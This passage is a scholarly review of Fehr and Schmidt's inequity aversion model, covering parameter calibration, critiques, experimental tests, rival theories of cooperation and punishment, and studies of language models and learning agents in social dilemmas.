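The lowest share a person will accept thus reveals their α. Someone who accepts a third but nothing less has an α of 1.

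The lowest share a person will accept gives a much more precise estimate of α when α is low than when it is high. An increase in α from 0 to 0.5 raises the lowest acceptable share from nothing to 25 per cent, but an increase from 4 to 10 raises it only from 44 to 48 per cent. The average α can therefore depend heavily on which value the researcher assigns to a few people who insist on nearly half.

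### Guilt from offers

Fehr and Schmidt inferred β from what proposers offer. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half. With a lower β, the best offer also depends on how likely responders are to reject it. Fehr and Schmidt chose this distribution to fit the existing ultimatum experiments:

| Share of people | α | Lowest share accepted | β | Best offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
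| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

They listed the values of α and β separately, but they assumed that α is at least as large as β, which leaves only one way to combine them. People with an α of 0 must have a β of 0. Those people account for everyone with a β of 0, so people with an α of 0.5 must have a β of 0.25, and everyone else has a β of 0.6.

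A selfish proposer does better by offering a third than by offering four ninths. Nine in ten responders accept a third, so that offer earns the proposer 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60 on average. Everyone accepts four ninths, but that offer earns only 0.56. A proposer with a β of 0.25 slightly prefers to offer four ninths, which has an expected utility of 0.528, compared with 0.525 for a third.

The inference is therefore sensitive to how many responders have a high α. If one responder in five had an α of 4, instead of one in ten, a selfish proposer would also do best by offering four ninths, so the offer would no longer distinguish someone with a little guilt from someone with none.

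### From bargaining to other games

Fehr and Schmidt used this distribution for their public goods predictions, and also for two market games where people behave very selfishly.

In one market game, nine sellers compete for a single buyer by offering a share of the gains from trade, and the buyer can accept only the highest offer. Alvin Roth and his colleagues ran this game in four countries, and within five or six periods the buyer was getting all the gains. Inequity aversion does not prevent this, because a seller who loses the sale earns nothing and has less than the buyer anyway, while a seller who bids slightly more can make some money and get ahead of the other sellers.

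In the other market game, one proposer makes an offer to several responders, and one of those who accept gets the money. A responder can prevent an unequal outcome only if all the others reject the offer too. If even one of them has an α of 0, the proposer can offer nothing. With five responders, the assumed distribution makes this likely:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

In an experiment by Werner Güth and his colleagues, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept nothing by the final period. Fehr and Schmidt considered this roughly consistent with their prediction of 83 per cent. The comparison is loose, though, because their figure refers to groups and the experimental one to individuals.

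### Binmore and Shaked's objections

The economists Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used inequity aversion as a case study in how their field could raise its standards. They argued that Fehr and Schmidt's data did not support the claims made for the theory.

One objection was to the calibration, which means choosing numbers that fit one set of data before applying them to another. Results from ultimatum experiments fit many different distributions of α. For example, they show that some people reject offers close to half, but not that exactly 10 per cent of people have an α of 4. Fehr and Schmidt described the proportions informally, putting the group with an α of 0.5 at "say, 30 percent" of subjects.

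Critics also objected to the assumption that people with a high α also have a high β. This matters most for punishment, because an enforcer needs enough guilt to contribute and enough envy to punish. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61 per cent of groups of four would meet their conditions for full contribution. If the values of α and β stayed the same but were uncorrelated, fewer than a quarter would. Experiments in which nobody plays both the ultimatum game and the public goods game cannot settle which figure is right.

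The critics also accused Fehr and Schmidt of testing the theory selectively and of changing their methods from one paper to the next. The choice of games does make the theory look more successful than it otherwise might. The market game with competing sellers does not test the distribution of α and β, since any values would lead to the same outcome. The linear model fails when people divide money with a passive stranger, as Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged in their original paper.

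In their reply, Fehr and Schmidt pointed out that Binmore and Shaked had withdrawn two of Shaked's earlier charges. They attributed one of these charges to an error in Shaked's analysis, possibly caused by a misprint in Proposition 4, which had "<" instead of "≤". The charge about calibration remained in dispute. Eckel and Gintis (2010) also defended the model, citing many other experiments that supported inequality aversion as a motive. Binmore and Shaked answered in a rejoinder that neither reply had challenged their facts.

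The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Many experiments can show that people dislike inequality without showing that one distribution of α and β explains their behaviour in every game. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt had called their own comparison across games "rather crude". As a better test, they proposed estimating each person's α and β in one experiment and using them to predict what that person does in another.

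### The same people in four games

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, ran such a test with 72 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. The students played four two-person games once each and learned the results only at the end. The researchers then paid them for one game chosen at random.

To measure α, they asked each student which of the 21 possible divisions of £20 they would accept as a responder. To measure β, they avoided offers altogether. Students chose repeatedly between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person, and an equal amount for both that ranged from £0 to £20. Someone who is indifferent between keeping £20 and getting £x each has

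20 − 20β = x, or β = 1 − x/20.

A student who is willing to share once the equal amount reaches £12 has a β of about 0.4. The other person cannot reject anything, so fear of rejection cannot be mistaken for guilt. Eleven students gave answers that did not imply a unique α or β, leaving 61 students.

The distribution of α, which measures envy, was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. They had put 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent of people in four ranges, and the measured figures were 31, 33, 23 and 13 per cent. Guilt, measured by β, was higher than they had assumed, with 56 per cent of students above 0.5 instead of 40 per cent. The two parameters were not correlated, and 23 of the 61 students had a β larger than their α.

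The researchers then used each student's α and β to predict their other choices. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, each player earned £14 if both cooperated and £10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned £17 and the cooperator £7. A second mover should return cooperation if their β is at least (17 − 14)/(17 − 7) = 0.3. The public goods game had a marginal return of 0.7, so a student with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing. A first mover who knows that 41 of the 61 students have a β above 0.3 should cooperate if their own α is below 0.52.

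| Choice | Students the model selects | Students who made it | Among those selected | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Return the first mover's cooperation | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

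(The first row leaves out two students who offered more than half. Some students with a β below 0.5 could also sensibly offer half, if they expected responders to be demanding.)

In the first three rows, the model predicts about the right number of students but mostly the wrong ones. For example, it predicted that 20 students would contribute nothing and 17 did, but only seven students were in both groups. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the model worked well.

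The last row has the opposite pattern. The model greatly overestimates how many students would return cooperation, but students with a high β were more than twice as likely as the others to do so. This prediction also depends least on beliefs, because a second mover already knows what the first mover did. In the other games, a wrong prediction may mean that the model is wrong about preferences or that students misjudged one another.

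Each student made most of these choices only once, and a single choice is a noisy measure of preferences. With 61 students, the experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because students who returned cooperation also offered more in the ultimatum game, contributed more to the public good and were more likely to cooperate as first movers.

Nine students cooperated in all these choices, and 11 did not cooperate in any of them. According to the model, people who cooperate first should have a low α, because they risk falling behind. But the nine cooperators had a slightly higher α than the other students, though the difference was not significant. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these nine may have been following a norm like tit-for-tat, cooperating themselves and expecting the same of others.

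The model predicts aggregate behaviour well, perhaps because it captures the combined effect of several motives. When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single α and β to all the students' choices, they got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution. Such estimates may help predict how often a group will cooperate in a familiar kind of game, but they are a poor basis for predicting who will cooperate or how people will behave in a new game that brings out different motives.

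### Does envy exceed guilt?

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates, they found:

| | Pooled estimate | 95 per cent interval | After correcting for possible publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.467 | 0.302 to 0.642 | 0.340 |
| β | 0.331 | 0.266 to 0.396 | 0.400 |

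The pooled α is larger than the pooled β, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed, but their intervals overlap and correcting for publication bias reverses the order. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of such bias, so the corrected figures are not necessarily better. α was larger in only 57 of the 140 cases in which a study estimated both numbers. About 40 per cent of all α estimates were zero or negative. A negative α means people are willing to give something up to help someone who is already ahead of them.

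Estimates of α were higher when people interacted strategically, as in the ultimatum game, while estimates of β were higher when one person chose between outcomes. In the ultimatum game, the proposer's offer is what puts the responder behind, and the responder may reject it partly to punish unkindness. The measured α would then reflect a wish to punish as well as a dislike of having less.

Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk, in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), allowed for this by estimating reciprocity separately. They also let the data determine the types of people, and found three. About 40 per cent of their subjects were strongly altruistic and about 50 per cent moderately so. Both types valued the other person's payoff even when they were behind, though less than when they were ahead. The remaining 10 per cent or so disliked being behind and were otherwise selfish.

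None of these types has both a clearly positive α and a clearly positive β, because the altruists show only guilt and the others only envy. None is purely selfish either, which agrees with a later review co-written by Fehr that describes purely self-interested people as a minority.

The assumption that α is at least as large as β therefore looks wrong for many people, and perhaps for most. It may hold on average in games where people can treat each other badly. Several of the model's more pessimistic predictions depend on this assumption. In the dollar game, a student with a β of 0.6 and an α of 1 gives only if the partner is at least 83 per cent likely to give. With an α of 0, the threshold is 56 per cent. In a group of ten with a marginal return of 0.75, contributors with a β of 0.6 could keep contributing with up to five free riders if they felt no envy, but with only one if they had an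 α of 1. However, people without envy would not pay to punish anyone.

Small differences in β can also determine whether people cooperate, which the averages don't show. Returning a gift in the dollar game requires a β of 1/3, which is just above the pooled average of 0.331 but below the corrected average of 0.400. If everyone had the average β, nobody would return a gift at the first value and everybody would at the second. Since people differ, the share of people above the threshold is more useful to know than the average.

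### Children, cultures and other animals

Children start rejecting unequal divisions that leave them worse off at an earlier age, and in more societies, than those that leave them better off. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Peter Blake and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of treats, and rejecting it left both with nothing. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were rejecting divisions that gave them less than the other child. Only children in Canada, Uganda and the United States also came to reject divisions that gave them more, and they did so at a later age.

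Children in the other four societies may still have felt guilty about having more. To reject an advantage in this game, a child must give up all of their own treats to remove a gap no larger than that amount. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, this requires a β of at least 1, which they considered implausible even for adults. A child with a β of 0.6 might gladly share but would still accept the larger portion. Rejecting a disadvantage, by contrast, can require only a small α. Some of the difference between the two aversions may therefore come from the game, although this would not explain why the societies differed from one another.

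In Nunnari and Pozzi's data, adults from France, Italy, Spain and Turkey disliked being ahead of others more than adults from the United States and northern Europe did.

Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal found a similar asymmetry when they reviewed research on animals in *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness* (2014). Members of many cooperative species protest when they get less than a partner for the same task. Animals much more rarely give something up because they have more than a partner, though researchers have seen apes do so. Brosnan and de Waal hypothesize that refusing an immediate advantage keeps a partner from becoming dissatisfied and so protects future cooperation.

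If this account is right, guilt may have evolved to substitute in part for patience, which it can replace in the repeated dollar game. The future benefit explains why guilt might have evolved, but not what a person is thinking when they share.

The hypothesis implies that people dislike being ahead of a long-term partner more than being ahead of a stranger. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman found that the strength of inequity aversion does depend on the relationship. But many people in laboratory experiments share with anonymous strangers they will never knowingly meet again. The hypothesis can explain this only if they are carrying over a habit from longer relationships.

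### Language models

Researchers have also run these games with large language models. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated an α of 0.45 and a β of 0.54 for Google's Gemma-7B, whereas people are usually assumed to have a higher α than β. They inferred β from average offers, which may also reflect the risk of rejection.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had models play a public goods game with optional sanctions. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B always contributed more than a quarter of their tokens. Among models trained to reason before answering, o1-mini contributed a quarter or less in 69 per cent of cases and o1-preview in 51 per cent. The rate for o3-mini was 0, 7 or 30 per cent, depending on its reasoning setting. Some of these figures come from a single run.

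Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models: Qwen3 (32B, 14B, 8B and 4B), Qwen2.5 (14B and 7B), Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-7B. Only Qwen3-32B reproduced the human decline in contributions, but it started by contributing 15 per cent of its endowment, whereas people start at about half. R1-Distill completed too few runs to be judged.

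Newer models vary just as widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's, so one model's result does not reliably predict its successor's.

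## Rival explanations of the same behaviour

People can cooperate, or pay to punish free riders, without disliking inequality in the way Fehr and Schmidt assume. They may care only about their share of the total, want the group to earn as much as possible, want to repay kindness and unkindness, or have misunderstood the game. These explanations often predict the same behaviour, so the most useful experiments are those in which they predict different behaviour.

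### A fair share of the total

The economists Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels developed a model of inequity aversion at about the same time as Fehr and Schmidt. In their model, a person's utility depends on two things, their own payoff and their share of everything the group receives:

Uᵢ = Uᵢ(xᵢ, σᵢ), where σᵢ = xᵢ/(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

For a given payoff, a person in a group of n is happiest when their share of the total is exactly 1/n. In a pair, an equal share means equal payoffs, so the two models usually make similar predictions. But in a larger group, someone who already has 1/n does not care how the others divide the rest.

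Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin tested this in 2002 by letting one person choose between two allocations for three people. Everyone could receive 575, or the chooser could receive 600 while the others received 900 and 300. The chooser gets a third of the total either way, so Bolton and Ockenfels predict they will take the 600. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, by taking the 600 the chooser would lose 150 × (α + β) from being behind one person and ahead of the other, and so would prefer equality if α + β is above 1/6. Fehr and Schmidt report that 54 per cent chose equality, though the other 46 per cent may simply have been selfish.

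People also pay to correct inequality between others. Suppose Anna has 100 tokens, Ben has none, and Carla, who has 50, can pay one token to take three from Anna. If Anna gives Ben nothing, Carla still has a third of the total, so in Bolton and Ockenfels's model she has no reason to punish Anna. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, each token she spends narrows Anna's lead over her by two and her own lead over Ben by one, so she will punish if α + β/2 is above 1. About 60 per cent of people in Carla's position punished, more than the 40 per cent who would do so under the distribution of α and β that Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

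The models also make different predictions about whom people punish. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005), students in Zurich played a three-person prisoner's dilemma and could then pay to reduce one another's payoffs. If two cooperated and one defected, the cooperators had 24 tokens each and the defector had 44. In one version, each token spent on punishment took 2.5 tokens from a defector but 3⅓ from a cooperator.

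A cooperator in this position has 24 of the group's 92 tokens, or 26.1 per cent. Spending one token to punish the defector would leave the cooperator with 23 of 88.5, or 26.0 per cent, while spending it to punish the other cooperator would leave 23 of 87.7, or 26.2 per cent. Someone who cared only about their share and their own money would therefore never punish the defector, though they might punish the other cooperator. But 45 of the 73 cooperators punished only defectors, five punished both, and none punished only cooperators.

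Bolton and Ockenfels had evidence from an ultimatum game that Werner Güth and Eric van Damme ran with a third person who could only receive money. Proposers gave this person little or nothing, and no responder clearly rejected an offer for that reason. Fehr and Schmidt's function also predicts this, so the experiment does not favour either model. If the proposer and the responder each get x and the third person gets nothing, the responder's utility is x − (β/2)x, which is still more than the zero from rejecting.

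### The total and the worst off

Charness and Rabin proposed that people care about the group's total payoff and about whoever has least:

Uᵢ = (1 − γ)xᵢ + γ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × sum of all payoffs].

Here γ is how much a person cares about the group, and δ is how much of that concern is for the worst off. (This δ is not the discount factor.) Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's function, this one allows people to make sacrifices for someone who is already richer. When Charness and Rabin offered people a choice between 400 each and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other person, 49 per cent chose the second. Nobody should choose it under Fehr and Schmidt's function, because the chooser loses money and falls behind.

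Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel compared the motives in 2004 with choices that did not affect the chooser's own payoff. In two of their games, the options and results were:

| Chooser's payoff | Others' payoffs, largest total | Others' payoffs, middle option | Others' payoffs, smallest total | Chose largest total | Chose smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 and 5 | 11 and 6 | 8 and 7 | 60% | 33% |
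| 12 | 11 and 2 | 8 and 3 | 5 and 4 | 27% | 53% |

Fehr and Schmidt's linear function mispredicts the majority's choice in both games. In the first game, the chooser gets less than both of the others, and the average gap is smallest when the total is smallest. In the second, the chooser gets more than both, so the average gap is smallest when the total is largest. Charness and Rabin's function can explain both results. The lowest payoff in the first game is always 4, so only the total matters. In the second game, a person with a δ above 2/3 will accept a total four points lower to raise the lowest payoff from 2 to 4.

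Fehr and Schmidt replied that the second result might also come from a dislike of being ahead that grows faster as the lead gets larger. It would have to grow very fast, though. If it were proportional to the square or even the cube of the lead, the chooser would prefer the middle option.

Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt questioned the first result because all of Engelmann and Strobel's subjects studied economics or business, where students learn early on that a larger total is desirable. They repeated the first game with 458 people. Among economists, 56 per cent chose the largest total and 26 per cent chose the most equal option. Among non-economists, the figures were 28 and 51 per cent. The subject pool clearly matters, but it does not fully explain the result, since more than a quarter of non-economists still chose the option with the largest total and the most inequality.

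It is less clear that concern for the total payoff and for the worst off matters when everyone can affect the outcome. In experiments on wages and effort, workers could raise the total by about five units for each unit that effort cost them, but they left the employer with more than they kept in fewer than 2 per cent of 480 cases. In an experiment by Akira Okada and Arno Riedl, a proposer could offer to share 3,000 points with two other people, or a smaller sum with only one of them, leaving the other with nothing. When the smaller sum was 2,500 or 2,800, 90 per cent of proposers excluded the third person. Someone who cared mainly about the total and the worst off would be unlikely to do that.

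Public goods games present another difficulty. In the four-person game with a return of 0.4, contributing a token lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6 and raises the group's total payoff by 0.6. A person who cares only about their own payoff and the total (δ = 0) will contribute everything if γ is above one half, whatever the others do, so they have no reason to give less in the last round than in the first.

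Concern for the worst off makes cooperation more conditional. In the dollar game, a person with a δ of 0.7 gives to a partner who gives if γ is above 0.37, but never to a partner who keeps. In the four-person game, a free rider does not stop such people from contributing as easily as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. If γ is above 0.57, they will go on matching another contributor, because that contributor would otherwise become the worst off. The function therefore does not easily explain why contributions collapse, and it does not explain costly punishment, which lowers the total and helps nobody. To account for punishment, Charness and Rabin added a version in which people care less about those who misbehave, and may even want to hurt them. This version needs three more parameters, and Fehr and Schmidt consider it almost impossible to test.

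### Repaying good and bad intentions

In these models, only the payoffs matter, not how they came about. In 1993 Rabin proposed a model of reciprocity in which people want to help those who mean well by them and hurt those who do not. He measured a player's kindness by comparing what the player gives the other with what the player could have given:

kindness = (payoff given − midpoint of the range)/(highest possible − lowest possible).

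The midpoint leaves out outcomes that would be worse for both. A person's utility is then

Uᵢ = xᵢ + (j's kindness to i) × (1 + i's kindness to j).

In the dollar game, giving has a kindness of ½ and keeping has a kindness of −½. Suppose both students expect each other to give, and each knows that the other expects it. Giving is worth 2 + ½ × 1½ = 2.75 and keeping is worth 3 + ½ × ½ = 3.25, so they will not give. But if each student has a quarter instead of a dollar, giving is worth 0.50 + 0.75 = 1.25 and keeping is worth 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.00, so mutual giving is an equilibrium. Mutual keeping is also an equilibrium, because each student would interpret the other's choice as hostile.

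Low stakes may well make people kinder, but the model predicts this because it adds an amount of money to a kindness score that has no units. Stating the payoffs in another currency could therefore change the prediction, which Fehr and Schmidt regard as a serious weakness.

Rabin's model differs most clearly from inequity aversion when a partner has no choice. If the rules force one student to give, the gift is neither kind nor unkind in his model, so the other student keeps. An inequity-averse student with a β of at least 1/3 would still give. Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith tested this in a game where one person moved first. Two thirds of second movers were kind when the first mover had chosen to be kind, compared with one third when the first mover had no alternative. Both models therefore seem partly right.

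The evidence on bad intentions is stronger. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher used an ultimatum game over 10 dollars in which the proposer could either keep 8 and offer 2 or choose one alternative, which varied between games. When the alternative was an equal split, 45 per cent of responders rejected the offer of 2, compared with only 9 per cent when the alternative was to keep all 10. Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts no difference, since accepting is worth 2 − 6α in both cases and a responder should reject if α is above 1/3.

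In another version, rejecting the offer cost each player 2 instead of leaving both with nothing. The responder would end up with 0 and the proposer with 6, so rejecting could not narrow the gap. Inequity aversion gives responders no reason to reject in this case, but 19 per cent did, compared with 56 per cent under the usual rule. Roughly a third of rejections under the usual rule may therefore come from a wish to punish, whether or not punishment makes the payoffs more equal.

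Good intentions have a less consistent effect. Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Ockenfels studied a sequential dilemma in which the first mover could give up 100 units to raise the second mover's payoff by 400. Second movers were no more generous after the first mover did this than when the first mover had no choice. James Cox found that people returned only about a third more to someone who had trusted them than they gave when the experimenter had set the same payoffs, so most of their generosity did not depend on trust.

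Rabin's original model covers two players who choose at the same time. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended it to larger groups and to games in which people take turns, by letting players revise their beliefs about one another's intentions as the game unfolds. In their model, conditional cooperation is an equilibrium of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. But the model has some implausible equilibria, such as one in which a proposer makes an offer that the responder is certain to reject, because each believes the other is hostile.

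Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher combined reciprocity with inequity aversion. In their model, a person is kind if they leave you with more than they have, and unkind if they leave you with less. Their kindness or unkindness counts for more if they could have acted differently, but it still counts if they could not. The model can therefore explain why people reject some unfair offers that nobody chose to make. It can also explain why a bystander punishes someone for being selfish towards another person. A theory in which people only repay how they themselves were treated cannot explain this. However, the combined model is much harder to solve.

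### What punishers want

Falk and colleagues also ran a version of their three-person dilemma in which a token spent on punishment took only one token from its target. A cooperator could not reduce a defector's lead by punishing, and would also fall behind the other cooperator. Yet 59.6 per cent of cooperators punished defectors, compared with 68.5 per cent when punishment was cheaper. Those who punished took about 8 tokens from each defector in both versions, so they spent roughly two and a half times as much when they could not close the gap. Falk and colleagues concluded that retaliation was the most important motive.

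When punishment was cheap, 40 per cent of defectors punished other defectors and 34 per cent punished cooperators. When punishment could not increase their lead, only one of 46 defectors punished anyone. Defectors therefore seem to have been motivated more by a wish to get ahead than by a sense of fairness.

In *Egalitarian motives in humans*, Christopher Dawes (not Robyn Dawes), Fowler and colleagues raise an objection to the argument about retaliation. A punisher who cannot narrow their own gap with a defector may still make the group as a whole more equal. Suppose two cooperators have 24 tokens each and a defector has 44, and one cooperator spends 10 to take 10 from the defector. The payoffs become 14, 24 and 34, which are less spread out than before. But the punisher is now the poorest of the three, so the motive would have to be more selfless than the dislike of inequality in Fehr and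 Schmidt's function. The objection also fails when a lone cooperator faces two defectors, because punishing them would only spread the payoffs further.

Dawes and colleagues then ran an experiment with no misbehaviour to punish. They put 120 students in California into groups of four and gave each student a random income. Everyone could see the others' incomes and pay one unit to raise or lower someone else's by three. The groups changed after each of the five rounds so that nobody met the same person twice.

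Sixty-eight per cent of the students paid at least once to reduce another person's income, and 74 per cent paid at least once to increase one. They used 71 per cent of their income-reducing tokens on people with above-average incomes and 62 per cent of their income-increasing tokens on people below the average. The person with the lowest income in a group spent almost twice as much on reducing others' incomes as the person with the highest. Reciprocity cannot explain this, since nobody had done anything to deserve reward or punishment. But some of the spending was not egalitarian, since people with below-average incomes paid 12 per cent of the time to reduce the incomes of others who were also below the average.

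People who take from high earners in the random income game also seem to punish free riders. In *The role of egalitarian motives in altruistic punishment*, Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) had people play both that game and a public goods game with punishment. They added random amounts to payoffs in the public goods game so that a low contributor was not always a high earner. Those who took more from people with high random incomes also punished low contributors more, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two behaviours.

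This supports a link between equality and punishment, but not exactly the one Fehr and Schmidt proposed. The link was statistically significant when Johnson and colleagues compared the target's income with the average of the rest of the group, but not when they compared it with the punisher's own income.

Experiments with theft can also separate inequity aversion from a desire for reciprocity. *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) reports an online experiment in which one player had 70 cents and another could take 20 of them. The thief started with 10, 30 or 70 cents, so the theft left the thief behind the victim, level with them or ahead. The victim could then pay 10 cents to take 30 from the thief. Theft made victims more likely to punish only when it left the thief ahead, even though they lost 20 cents in every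 case.

*Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* points out that nobody in this experiment fell behind without being robbed, so victims may have been punishing theft, but only when it also left them worse off than the thief. Bone and Raihani, in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge*, concluded more moderately that revenge and a wish for equal payoffs both play a part. Punishers in their experiment could choose how much to take, and most often took just enough to make payoffs equal. But when they could take any amount for a fixed price, they most often took enough to end up ahead.

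The latest and largest comparison uses six such games. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, recruited representative samples of 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person made 12 decisions about whether to punish someone who had or had not stolen 20 pence. The table shows how many people's decisions exactly matched each strategy:

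| Strategy | People |
|---|---|
| Never punish | 873 |
| Punish if it makes everyone's payoffs more equal | 136 |
| Punish if it avoids being behind | 129 |
| Punish anyone who steals, to uphold a norm | 24 |
| Punish those who steal from oneself, to deter them | 15 |
| Take revenge for any loss, even one a computer caused | 11 |
| Punish to get ahead or improve one's position | 6 |
| None of these | 816 |

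Someone who punishes bad intentions would not punish a player for a theft that a computer chose, so they would be classified under deterrence or norms rather than revenge. Even if all three count as reciprocity, they cover only 50 people, compared with 265 whose punishment depended on unequal payoffs. However, many people fitted no strategy. A common pattern was to punish only when the thief had robbed somebody else. When Claessens and colleagues added this pattern to their statistical model, the evidence for general egalitarianism weakened.

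The apparent contradiction between these results and those of Falk and colleagues may come from a difference between the games. A defector in the Zurich dilemma always ended up ahead of the cooperators, but in four of the five games where Claessens and colleagues' participants were victims, the thief did not end up ahead of them. People may mostly want to punish those who get ahead at others' expense, and may do so even if they cannot close the gap.

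### Mistakes and learning

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argue that much of the giving in public goods games comes from misunderstanding rather than generosity. On this view, players are self-interested throughout, but may give something at first because they don't understand how their contributions affect their earnings, and gradually learn to keep more.

Games played with computers are a good test of whether inequity aversion explains contributions. A computer earns no money, so a player has nobody to envy or feel guilty towards, and Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts that the player will contribute nothing. But people who were told they were playing with computers still contributed, and they gave more when the computers contributed more. Many supposed conditional cooperators may therefore just be confused.

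Burton-Chellew and West also hid the public good. As Live Science reports, they told players only that they could put money into a "black box" and would get some amount back according to a formula. These players contributed about as much as people in the ordinary game, without knowing that anyone else benefited. Players gave less when they saw more clearly how their payoffs were determined.

Under the learning rule the researchers describe in PsyPost, players who earn more after changing their contribution keep changing it in the same direction, and those who earn less reverse direction. This rule helped explain people's choices in all three versions of the game, while rules based on concern for others did not.

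Such learning can be slow. With a return of 0.4, contributing another token lowers a player's earnings by 0.6, but if the other players happen to contribute two more tokens in the same round, the player's earnings rise by 0.2 and the extra contribution seems to have helped. Over many rounds, though, players who learn this way will tend to contribute less, even if they never work out why.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) defend the same view in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. This view offers an explanation even for the recovery of contributions when an experimenter restarts the game, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence against learning. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, a talk abstract from the University of Trento, attributes the recovery to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

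Critics have questioned explanations based on confusion and learning. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information. Simple learning could not produce the usual decline in contributions, and confusion did not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they were. In another experiment, telling people which choices would maximise their own income and the group's made no clear difference to how much they gave.

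In 2024, researchers repeated the computer experiments but made participants answer every question about the payoffs correctly before they could play. Only 2.5 to 4 per cent then misunderstood the game. The researchers concluded that people give to humans mainly because of social preferences, and that people playing with computers might be following social norms out of habit. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) rejected that conclusion in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. One reason for caution is that people who have just had to learn the payoffs may understand them better than participants in an ordinary experiment.

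Confusion probably inflates contributions, especially in early rounds, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation. Fischbacher and Gächter's students were as willing to match others' contributions after ten rounds as before them, which is hard to explain if they had been learning that giving does not pay. Confusion also does not easily explain behaviour in simpler games, where a second mover who returns cooperation, or a responder who turns down two dollars, only has to compare two outcomes. Confused players would also be unlikely to single out defectors for punishment as consistently as Falk and colleagues' cooperators did.

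### Which findings each explanation covers

| Explanation | Free-riding in the final period | Conditional cooperation | Costly punishment | Sensitivity to intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (Fehr and Schmidt) | Yes, if some people are selfish | Yes | Only if it narrows a gap | No |
| Share of the total (Bolton and Ockenfels) | Yes, if some people are selfish | Yes | Yes, but often with the wrong target | No |
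| Total payoff and the worst off | Only by selfish people | Partly, from concern for the worst off | No | No |
| Reciprocity | Yes, if some people are selfish | Yes | Yes, but not by bystanders unless they also dislike inequality | Yes, more for harm than for kindness |
| Confusion and learning | Yes | Partly | No | No |

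## Learning agents in dilemmas that unfold over time

Fehr and Schmidt's function compares payoffs once, when the game is over. People who share a fishery or an irrigation system earn at different times, and the harm from defecting comes later still, so they have no single point at which to compare payoffs. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended the function to games of a thousand moves and tested it on computer agents that learned to play them.

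In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. When several agents learn at once, each one's situation keeps changing because the others are adjusting their policies. For these agents, "guilt" and "envy" are only penalties in the reward and don't require the agents to feel anything.

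### Comparing running totals

Suppose agent A eats an apple worth 1 in the first step, agent B eats one in the second, and neither eats in the third. They end up with equal totals, but if they compared rewards step by step, each would be ahead once and behind once. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, each would finish with 1 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 they would get if neither ate.

To avoid this, Hughes and colleagues give each agent a running total that fades with time:

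eᵢ(t) = δλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t).

Here rᵢ(t) is the agent's reward at step t, δ is the discount factor, and λ is another number between 0 and 1. The agent then learns from its reward minus penalties for differences between the totals:

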